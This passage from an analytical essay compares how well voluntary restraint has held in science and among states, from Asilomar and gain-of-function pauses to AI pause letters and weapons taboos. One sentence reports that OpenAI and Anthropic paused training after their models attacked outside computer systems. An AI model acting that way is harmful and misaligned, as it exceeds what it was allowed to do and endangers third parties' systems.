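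Asilomar's organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which critics consider the hardest questions. Berg later defended this as the only way to settle anything in the time available. The historian Susan Wright and others have replied that people who wanted the research to continue had decided which of its risks counted. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was starting a secret weapons programme that would use the same methods. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days. If so, Asilomar's success on laboratory safety is no reason to expect similar success when scientists disagree about what a technology is for.

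### Bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details of the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and kept to it for a year.

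The pause required less of the researchers than it seemed to. The two teams had already done the disputed experiments, and both papers appeared in full by mid-2012, so the moratorium delayed only the follow-up work. The researchers also had good reason to wait, because the US government funded both teams and was still deciding which experiments it would pay for.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Some scientists had campaigned for the halt, but the government didn't need the consent of the rest. The halt bound only people who wanted federal money, and officials asked everyone else to stop voluntarily. It lasted until December 2017, when a case-by-case review replaced it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding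 for such research.

### Edited children and mirror bacteria

CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of editing genes, made it realistic to alter a human embryo and so change every cell of the resulting child and of that child's descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. They allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue.

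In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. He had told several scientists abroad about his plans, and none stopped him. He also claimed support from a 2017 report in which the US National Academies said that trials might be permissible under strict conditions. That was a very generous reading, since the conditions limited trials to serious diseases with no reasonable alternative. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

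He Jiankui's experiment shows that disapproval alone did not stop a determined scientist, though the norm may still have deterred others. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos, but held back when his government called it premature. The norm also required most researchers to give up very little, because doctors have little need for the technique. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and use a healthy one.

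Companies have begun to test scientists' restraint on editing human embryos. By late 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards edited embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said that it would not go ahead unless research showed the method to be safe. That year three bodies representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Every year since 2015, Congress has also barred the US drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos, though a company could look for a more permissive country.

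Scientists called for restraint on mirror bacteria before anybody could make them. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought building one would take at least a decade, and asked that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for it. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

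A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium in 2025, but at the start of 2026 the restrictions were still mostly recommendations and researchers' own decisions not to do the work. Scientists disagreed about where the limit should be. Single mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists object to limits on the tools for making them. Other scientists would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, because it would make a whole mirror bacterium much easier to build. Nobody has yet been able to build a mirror bacterium, so two years of compliance is weak evidence that scientists would refrain if they could. By Collingridge's reasoning, this is the best time to agree on limits, because hardly anyone would lose a job or an investment.

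### AI researchers ask for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in January 2017. The meeting produced 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both signed. Unlike the 1975 conference at the same venue, the meeting did not name any experiment that anyone should stop.

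The institute's open letter of March 2023 was more specific, asking every laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Elon Musk, who launched xAI a few months later. No leading developer agreed to pause. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have come close to doing what the letter asked, for its own reasons.

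Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying safety on the models of that period to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that slowing down is worthwhile now, since current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study and AI has begun to speed up its own development. He is right to ask what a pause is for, and Berg's group stopped for a clear purpose, which was to hold a meeting and rank the experiments. But by the time models were worth studying, the companies had far more to lose by slowing down. Amodei is also not a neutral judge, since his company would have had to pause in 2023.

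In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The 2015 statement on gene editing set nearly the same conditions. But the main scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China backed the gene-editing statement, and laws in many countries already restricted editing embryos. The AI statement had no such institutional or legal backing, and companies openly trying to build superintelligence continued.

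The signatories of the July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, were all employees of frontier developers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the letter with an early count of 1,224 names, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to a tally Mowshowitz quotes, about 10 percent of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

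The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down later, because each company is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz considers this wise, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether it is time to slow down. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the letter softens the danger to attract signatures, using phrases that could mean either today's security problems or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate. It helped get the companies' endorsement, but it also allows a company to endorse the letter without changing anything.

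OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while they investigated incidents in which their models had attacked outside computer systems. Fortune attributes the pause partly to the letter, though the incidents alone were an obvious reason to stop. It adds that both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it began training a new internal model on 28 August, one month after the letter. Anthropic delayed a training run later in the year.

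### Mathematicians and OpenAI

OpenAI's new model soon solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 11 September 2026, about a week after the news, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. They argue that a solution matters mainly because people gain understanding by finding, explaining and simplifying it, and that answers produced in bulk could destroy that process.

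More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The page also includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who expects the objections to seem weaker over time. He points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb.

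The declaration led to a request for a particular halt, though it did not ask for one itself. After it appeared, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its nine members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. They have no power over any company's decisions.

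AGMAI consulted mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The paper first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then sets out how companies that continue should publish their results. A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results and said it had drawn on the group's advice.

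| What the advisers asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub and said it was looking at alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
| Publish the time and estimated cost of each result | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours for the average result |
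| Include a version that a computer can check, as far as possible | Included a complete one for 42 percent of results |
| Say how many problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had tried about 4,000 |
| Pay for work to understand the results, and let independent bodies allocate the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The figures on prompts and checked proofs come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which also reports three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that needed repairs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI argues that it must keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop useful tools for scientists, and says it is working to release the model.

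The advice probably affected how OpenAI published. Earlier in September it had announced more than 100 solutions without details, whereas in October it published the papers, many checked proofs and the number of problems attempted. OpenAI could not have met every request in one week, but it followed the advice most closely where doing so required little sacrifice, and it rejected the request to stop. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses the company of ignoring the group's central premise and urges mathematicians to stop working with it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports a milder reaction from the advisers, who called the release a beginning.

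The mathematicians were in a weaker position than Berg's group, because Berg and his colleagues offered to postpone experiments they could have done themselves, while the medallists wanted somebody else to stop. Mathematicians can withhold their labour, which matters because OpenAI says it wants people to understand and use the results. But a refusal to cooperate would work only if most of them joined in, and many will want to read the proofs.

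### Why some restraint lasted

These cases may differ because restraint lasts longer where few people can do the work, where funders can enforce the rules, where the danger threatens the researchers themselves, and where there is little money to be made.

| Case | Few practitioners? | Could funders or others enforce it? | Were practitioners at risk? | Little money at stake? | Did restraint last? |
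|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes | Yes, through journals | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | At first | Yes | Yes | At first | Yes, until the rules were relaxed |
| Bird flu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a year, then by order |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Partly, through law | No | Until recently | Mostly, with one known breach |
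| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | So far |
| Frontier AI | Few companies | No | Yes | No | It never began |
| Mathematics by AI | Few companies | No | Only their profession | No | It never began |

The two fission attempts make the most useful comparison, because many of the same people took part in both. In 1939 Szilard could only ask physicists not to publish, and one refusal in Paris ended the effort. In 1940 Breit had the support of journal editors, so a physicist who disagreed had nowhere prominent in America to publish. This supports the idea that enforcement matters, although the enforcers were editors rather than funders. But the war had begun between the two attempts, and France had fallen by the end of June 1940, so Joliot's laboratory was no longer an obstacle. Enforcement may have been possible only because most physicists had already changed their minds.

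Personal danger seems to restrain scientists less than one might expect, though it helped in some cases. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, credits the early push for secrecy to a small group of foreign-born physicists, several of whom had fled fascism. At Asilomar, lawyers warned the biologists that they could be liable if an experiment hurt someone, and participants recalled that this focused their attention. But many employees of frontier developers believe they are building something that could kill them, and the work continues. A researcher who stops while everyone else carries on loses the benefits of the work and is hardly any safer.

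Having few practitioners is not enough to make restraint last either, since frontier AI lacks lasting restraint even though only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. The main differences between frontier AI and the fields where restraint lasted are money and enforcement, so those two conditions probably matter most. The evidence can't separate their effects, because researchers depend least on public grants in the fields with the most money.

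Heritable gene editing fits the explanation worst. Thousands of laboratories can use CRISPR, and the risk falls on the children rather than the scientists, yet the norm has mostly survived for more than a decade, helped by the law and a lack of demand. This suggests a simpler explanation for several of the cases, the one Downs and colleagues gave for treaties: restraint lasted where it required giving up little. The biologists of 1974 gave up two kinds of experiment for a few months, the flu researchers had already finished their most important experiments, and nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium.

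Like the one-third rule, this explanation rests on cases with known outcomes. Eight cases are also too few to test four conditions that tend to occur together. The list leaves out scientists who dropped an experiment without telling anyone, as Berg might have done in 1971 if he had not gone on to lead a public campaign. If such quiet decisions are common, scientists restrain themselves more often than the famous cases suggest.

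The embryo-editing companies will be a better test of how much funding matters, because private money is arriving while the scientific norm stays the same. If they wait for the safety evidence and public agreement that the 2015 statement required, funding matters less than the other cases suggest. Frontier developers already get their money from customers and investors, who mostly want the work to go faster. None of these funders is in the position of the NIH in 1976, which funded a field and could also tell its researchers to be careful.

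## Have norms restrained powerful states?

Governments can gain far more than scientists by breaking a norm, especially in a war they are losing, and they can hide it better. A norm that holds among armies and spy agencies is therefore stronger evidence that norms can restrain powerful actors than a year without flu experiments is.

### Nuclear weapons and the case for a taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The United States later lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in a 1999 article and in her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributes much of this restraint to a norm. She thinks that American leaders gradually came to regard using the bomb as wrong, and that those who didn't still had to take into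 account the people who did.

An alternative explanation is deterrence, in which each side holds back because it fears a nuclear reply. Tannenwald accepts that this explains a good deal about the United States and the Soviet Union. But it can't easily explain restraint towards countries that couldn't reply in kind, such as North Vietnam, or Iraq in 1991. She also points out that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. The attackers evidently didn't expect a nuclear response, although Israel and Britain could both have delivered one.

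Tannenwald then looked at what officials said in private. In 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a meeting that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to go. Neither man shared the feeling, so their complaint is good evidence that the taboo was an obstacle, much like the excuses American officials later made for keeping landmines in Korea. In 1950, President Truman had told reporters that using the bomb was under consideration, and the British prime minister flew to Washington within days to object.

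Other scholars think nuclear weapons weren't very useful in these wars. There were few good targets in Korea, and the generals wanted to save their small stockpile for a possible war in Europe. Scientists who advised the Pentagon on Vietnam concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would achieve little against scattered troops in forests, while American bases would make excellent targets if China or the Soviet Union gave the other side nuclear weapons. Before the 1991 war with Iraq, General Colin Powell had his staff work out how many small nuclear weapons it would take to wreck one Iraqi division in the desert. The number was so large that he considered the idea impractical.

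The explanations are hard to separate because they overlap, and the same official could give all of them in one meeting. A president who rejects a nuclear strike because it would outrage allies and voters is weighing consequences, but that outrage would exist only because other people think the strike is wrong. The norm therefore affects the decision even if the president feels no revulsion. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a "tradition" rather than a taboo because he thinks leaders mainly worry about their reputation and about setting a precedent.

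Russia did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but its restraint is also hard to attribute to a norm alone. President Putin hinted repeatedly at nuclear use, and American officials took the danger seriously in the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating. Washington privately threatened severe consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed any use of nuclear weapons. Russia had reason to fear retaliation and the loss of China's support, and a nuclear strike might not have saved its position anyway.

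### What Americans say they would do

If there is a taboo against using nuclear weapons, ordinary people should reject them even when they would work better than the alternatives. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this on several hundred Americans in *Atomic Aversion*. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and the president could destroy the laboratory with either nuclear or conventional missiles. Both options were expected to kill the same number of civilians.

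When nuclear and conventional missiles each had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles had only a 45 percent chance, just over half did. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mostly by their usefulness. People who opposed the strike seemed mainly worried that other countries would follow the example and one day use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This worry about precedent seems closer to Paul's tradition than to Tannenwald's taboo.

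In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) describe giving a representative sample of Americans a much harsher choice in July 2015, modelled on Truman's decision in 1945. In the story, Iran starts a war by attacking an American aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 sailors, a detail Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* compares to Pearl Harbor. The president can either invade and lose another 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Different participants saw different versions of the bombing.

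| Bombing option, compared with an invasion | Preferred the bombing | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% | 59% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | 48% | 59% |
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% | At least 59% |

In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino cite these figures again as evidence that most Americans don't treat the first use of nuclear weapons as taboo and are not deeply committed to sparing civilians. The most useful comparison here is between the two options that kill 100,000 people. Because the deaths are equal, the 11-point gap is a rough estimate of how much people object to nuclear weapons as such. That aversion was too small to turn a majority against the strike.

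Another version offered a way to end the war without an invasion or a bombing. Iran's supreme leader would give up political power but remain a spiritual figure, with immunity from prosecution. Preble (2017) recounts in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that 41.1 percent accepted this deal, but 40.3 percent still chose the nuclear strike, so saving soldiers can't have been their only motive. Preble also mentions a 2013 Gallup poll in which nine out of ten Americans had an unfavourable opinion of Iran, so support for a nuclear strike might have been lower against a less disliked enemy.

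Later studies found more resistance to nuclear use. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports an experiment from autumn 2024 in which 2,957 Americans read versions of the Iran story that varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the story gave no figure for American deaths, 13.8 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 percent did, still fewer than the 56 percent Sagan and Valentino found with 20,000 at risk. About 70 percent of all choices were to continue the ground war. Opinion may have shifted since 2015, but the 2024 participants were paid volunteers with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable.

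The list of options also mattered. Among people who could choose only between the ground war and a strike killing 2 million, 27.6 percent chose the strike. When the researchers added a strike killing 100,000, 40 percent chose one of the two strikes. Some participants said that the smaller strike seemed reasonable by comparison. An adviser who wanted a president to use a nuclear weapon could therefore make approval more likely by also presenting a deadlier strike.

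Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the question about bombing an Iranian city with conventional weapons, but asked some people about law and ethics first. Those people were much less likely to approve the attack, according to UMass Amherst. More than 80 percent of participants agreed that armies should never target civilians. In another survey from UMass Amherst, 83 percent said another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. Together with the Iran results, this suggests that many Americans hold the norm but set it aside when a scenario gives them a strong enough reason, unless someone reminds them of it.

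Surveys of the public may be a poor guide to what leaders would do, partly because presidents have lawyers and generals to advise them. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) found that American officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the public to support nuclear use. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) also found substantial differences between British members of parliament and citizens. Reid Pauly's study of Cold War wargame records found that the American officials and experts who played rarely wanted to use nuclear weapons, even in a simulation.

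But public opinion may influence whether officials support using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Herzog and three colleagues (2025) asked officials to imagine that Iran had killed thousands of their country's troops with chemical weapons. Some read that about 80 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that the same share opposed it. Among American government employees, 57 percent of the first group would recommend a nuclear strike, compared with 34 percent of the second. Among British members of parliament, the shares were 35 percent and 19 percent, but this sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

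The officials in these experiments knew that nobody would die. An American president can also order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, so the average view among officials matters less than one person's. The experiments make a strong universal taboo unlikely, but they can't show how a particular leader would act, and a survey is not enough reason to dismiss an eighty-year record without nuclear use.

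### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia now holds the veto that the Soviet Union had.

President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, after advisers told him that the weapons were unreliable in battle and that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. With nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, the country lost little by stopping. By the standard Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, the convention required almost nothing of the United States.

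The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, helped to administer it, and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the mid-1970s the government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

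Western governments suspected much about the Soviet biological weapons programme but learned its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of Biopreparat's directors, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they would also have exposed the Soviet laboratories.

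The convention may be one reason the Soviet government hid its programme at great expense instead of leaving the treaty. But the secrecy also had a military purpose, since an open programme might have led the United States to restart its own. In 2001 the American government rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. The State Department has since reported that it believes Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, though Russia denies having one.

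### Chemical weapons

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) asks why governments came to treat gas as worse than high explosives, which also kill horribly. He thinks the timing of the first ban helped. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, before any of them had a working one. That fits Collingridge's point that technology is easiest to control early. The promise didn't prevent gas warfare, but it gave later critics a rule to cite. When Germany released chlorine near Ypres in 1915, it used cylinders, and its defenders argued that the ban covered only shells.

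Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, governments agreed not to use it in war, but they could still stockpile it, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. In the Second World War, European armies had large stocks but didn't use them on the battlefield.

Deterrence explains well why the two sides didn't gas each other in Europe, since both could have retaliated. It explains American restraint in the Pacific less well. By 1945 Japan had little ability to respond to an American gas attack, and some American officers argued that gas would save lives in the island battles, but the United States still didn't use it. Price argues that the norm had also affected military preparation years earlier, because officers who found gas distasteful had neglected to train or plan for it. If he is right, the norm was partly responsible for the weapon's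 poor military value.

The main violators of the norm against chemical weapons chose victims who couldn't retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Iraq faced few penalties at the time because Western governments and the Soviet Union preferred it to Iran. If the norm had been the main restraint, states should have spared weak enemies as well as strong ones.

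The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits possession as well as use. Members must declare their stocks, destroy them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Some 193 states have joined. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stock, which was also the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Russia, which had owned more than half of the total, finished destroying its share in 2017.

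The destruction of chemical weapons is the largest change in behaviour in any of these cases, but the Chemical Weapons Convention was not the only cause. The US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons in 1985, partly to make room for newer ones, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks. The convention raised the target from most to all, and inspectors watched the work. North Korea never joined, and South Korea's government believes the North still has thousands of tonnes. This contrast suggests that the convention made a difference, although a government as isolated as North Korea's would probably have kept its weapons anyway.

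Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under a treaty with inspectors, whereas the Soviet Union had built a huge biological arsenal under a treaty without them. But inspectors mostly check what a government declares. Britain accused Russian agents of using Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had never declared, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denied both charges.

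Syria broke the norm against chemical weapons most openly. In August 2013 government forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, into the suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, perhaps as many as 1,400. President Obama, who had earlier called chemical weapons a "red line", prepared to bomb Syria. Russia then helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back. Its forces continued to drop chlorine, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

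The United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base in response, and a year later it struck again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack in Douma. Western governments imposed sanctions, and in 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights. In all, President Bashar al-Assad lost most of his declared stockpile and some aircraft, but this didn't lose him the war. Russia shielded him at the Security Council, his army recaptured much of the country, and he stayed in power until December 2024, when rebels drove him out for reasons mostly unrelated to chemical weapons.

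Syria was punished more than Iraq was in the 1980s, which suggests that the norm had become stronger, but the punishment was too small to stop a government fighting for survival. The norm's effect is also hard to separate from that of force, since Assad surrendered his stockpile under the threat of American bombing and the United States later struck Syria. The norm probably explains why the United States made that threat over gas, when Syrian forces had already killed far more people with bullets and ordinary bombs.

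### Cyber operations

In July 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer break-ins. They should also help countries under attack, report security flaws, and not knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory.

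The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow these norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denied involvement, though it could have argued that the peacetime rule did not apply because the two countries were already fighting in eastern Ukraine. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had spent years inside the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt these services in a crisis. Governments have reaffirmed the eleven norms several times since 2015, and in 2025 they agreed on a permanent UN forum to discuss them. Attacks that the norms prevented are difficult to find, though a state that decided against an attack would have no reason to announce it.

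There is better evidence about a narrower promise, which Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. They said that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. Ordinary spying on governments remained acceptable. Finnemore suggests that starting with one influential country may have been deliberate, because others were likely to follow. The G20 did so within two months.

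In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It counted about 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. This fall of more than 80 percent makes the promise look effective, even though it carried no penalty.

But most of the fall came before the promise. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. Its figures also include only the hacking it could detect, so it could have mistaken a shift to fewer, more skilful Chinese hackers for a halt.

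American pressure could account for both the decline and the promise. In 2013 Mandiant, a company that FireEye later bought, traced a long series of thefts to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. The United States indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, shortly before the decline began. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions over hacking, and in late August the *Washington Post* reported that his officials were preparing to use it. Within two weeks a senior Chinese security official was in Washington to negotiate. On this account, Xi made the promise to avoid sanctions just before a state visit, and the norm was more a statement of what the two governments had agreed than a reason they agreed to it.

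Xi also had reasons of his own. He was fighting corruption and wanted firmer control of the army, where some officers apparently hacked companies for private clients. At the end of 2015 he moved the army's cyber units into a new force under central command. This explanation fits the early start of the decline and FireEye's observation that break-ins also fell in 25 other countries, most of which had no agreement with China when the decline began. It also fits the later shift of much of the hacking from the army to the civilian Ministry of State Security.

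By 2018, when the two countries were in a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. That December, prosecutors charged two men with working for the ministry to steal business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. In 2020 they charged two more, who had allegedly also looked for weaknesses in the computer networks of firms developing Covid vaccines. The security company CrowdStrike reported that Chinese intrusions of all kinds rose by 150 percent in 2024, though that figure includes ordinary espionage, which the promise did not cover.

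The promise may still have had some effect, because it gave Xi a public reason to rein in the army's hackers and gave American diplomats a standard to cite. But the evidence doesn't show that it stopped the thefts, since a reorganisation and a threat of sanctions could have produced much the same pattern without it.

### Military AI

The newest of these norms concern armies' use of AI, such as to choose targets or steer drones. Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives on the subject by 2024. They think such norms spread only if key states find them acceptable, outsiders can check compliance, and somebody can enforce them. Compliance is particularly hard to check with AI because, while inspectors can count missiles, a software update can change what a drone does without changing how it looks, and armies keep their software secret.

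The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

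Sixty countries is close to a third of the world's states, the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a cascade to become possible. REAIM reached that level twice and then lost support, so it may be one of the stalled cases that their examples leave out. But the three texts differed and the American government had changed by 2026, so some of the drop may have little to do with the norm.

The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states, mostly American allies and partners, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states promise to review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had required testing and senior approval for autonomous weapons since 2012, so the declaration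 mostly described existing US policy. Sweijs and Romansky report that critics faulted both the declaration and REAIM's first text for not defining "responsible AI".

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was more specific, but neither government is known to have wanted to let AI make that decision.

Meanwhile, the military advantages of autonomy have grown. Ukraine and Russia both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which makes a drone that can find its own way to a target much more valuable. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and to seek contracts that allow any lawful use. The order doesn't breach the American declaration, which never prohibited lawful uses, but it shows how little the declaration constrained the Pentagon. As of late 2026, there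 was no well-documented case of an army cancelling, delaying or redesigning a weapon because of either set of promises.

### Applying the three tests

Governments accused of breaking these norms have usually denied the act instead of defending it. For example, Syria blamed the rebels for the 2013 sarin attack, and China and Russia say they don't carry out cyberattacks. These denials suggest that the norms exist, by Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning about excuses. But denial is easy and also helps governments avoid sanctions, and it isn't enough to meet the tests set out earlier.

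| Case | Did behaviour change after adoption? | Did it change more than among comparable non-adopters? | Did the norm hold when breaking it would have paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-use | Unclear, because the norm grew gradually after 1945 | No state offers a comparison; in one survey, nuclear weapons cost a strike 11 points of support | Yes, though deterrence and limited usefulness also explain it |
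| Biological weapons | The United States had already stopped; the Soviet Union expanded | No evidence of it | No, in the Soviet case |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, members destroyed their declared stocks, though some had begun earlier | Probably, but few states stayed outside | Often, but not in Iraq or Syria |
| UN cyber norms | No visible change | No evidence of it | No |
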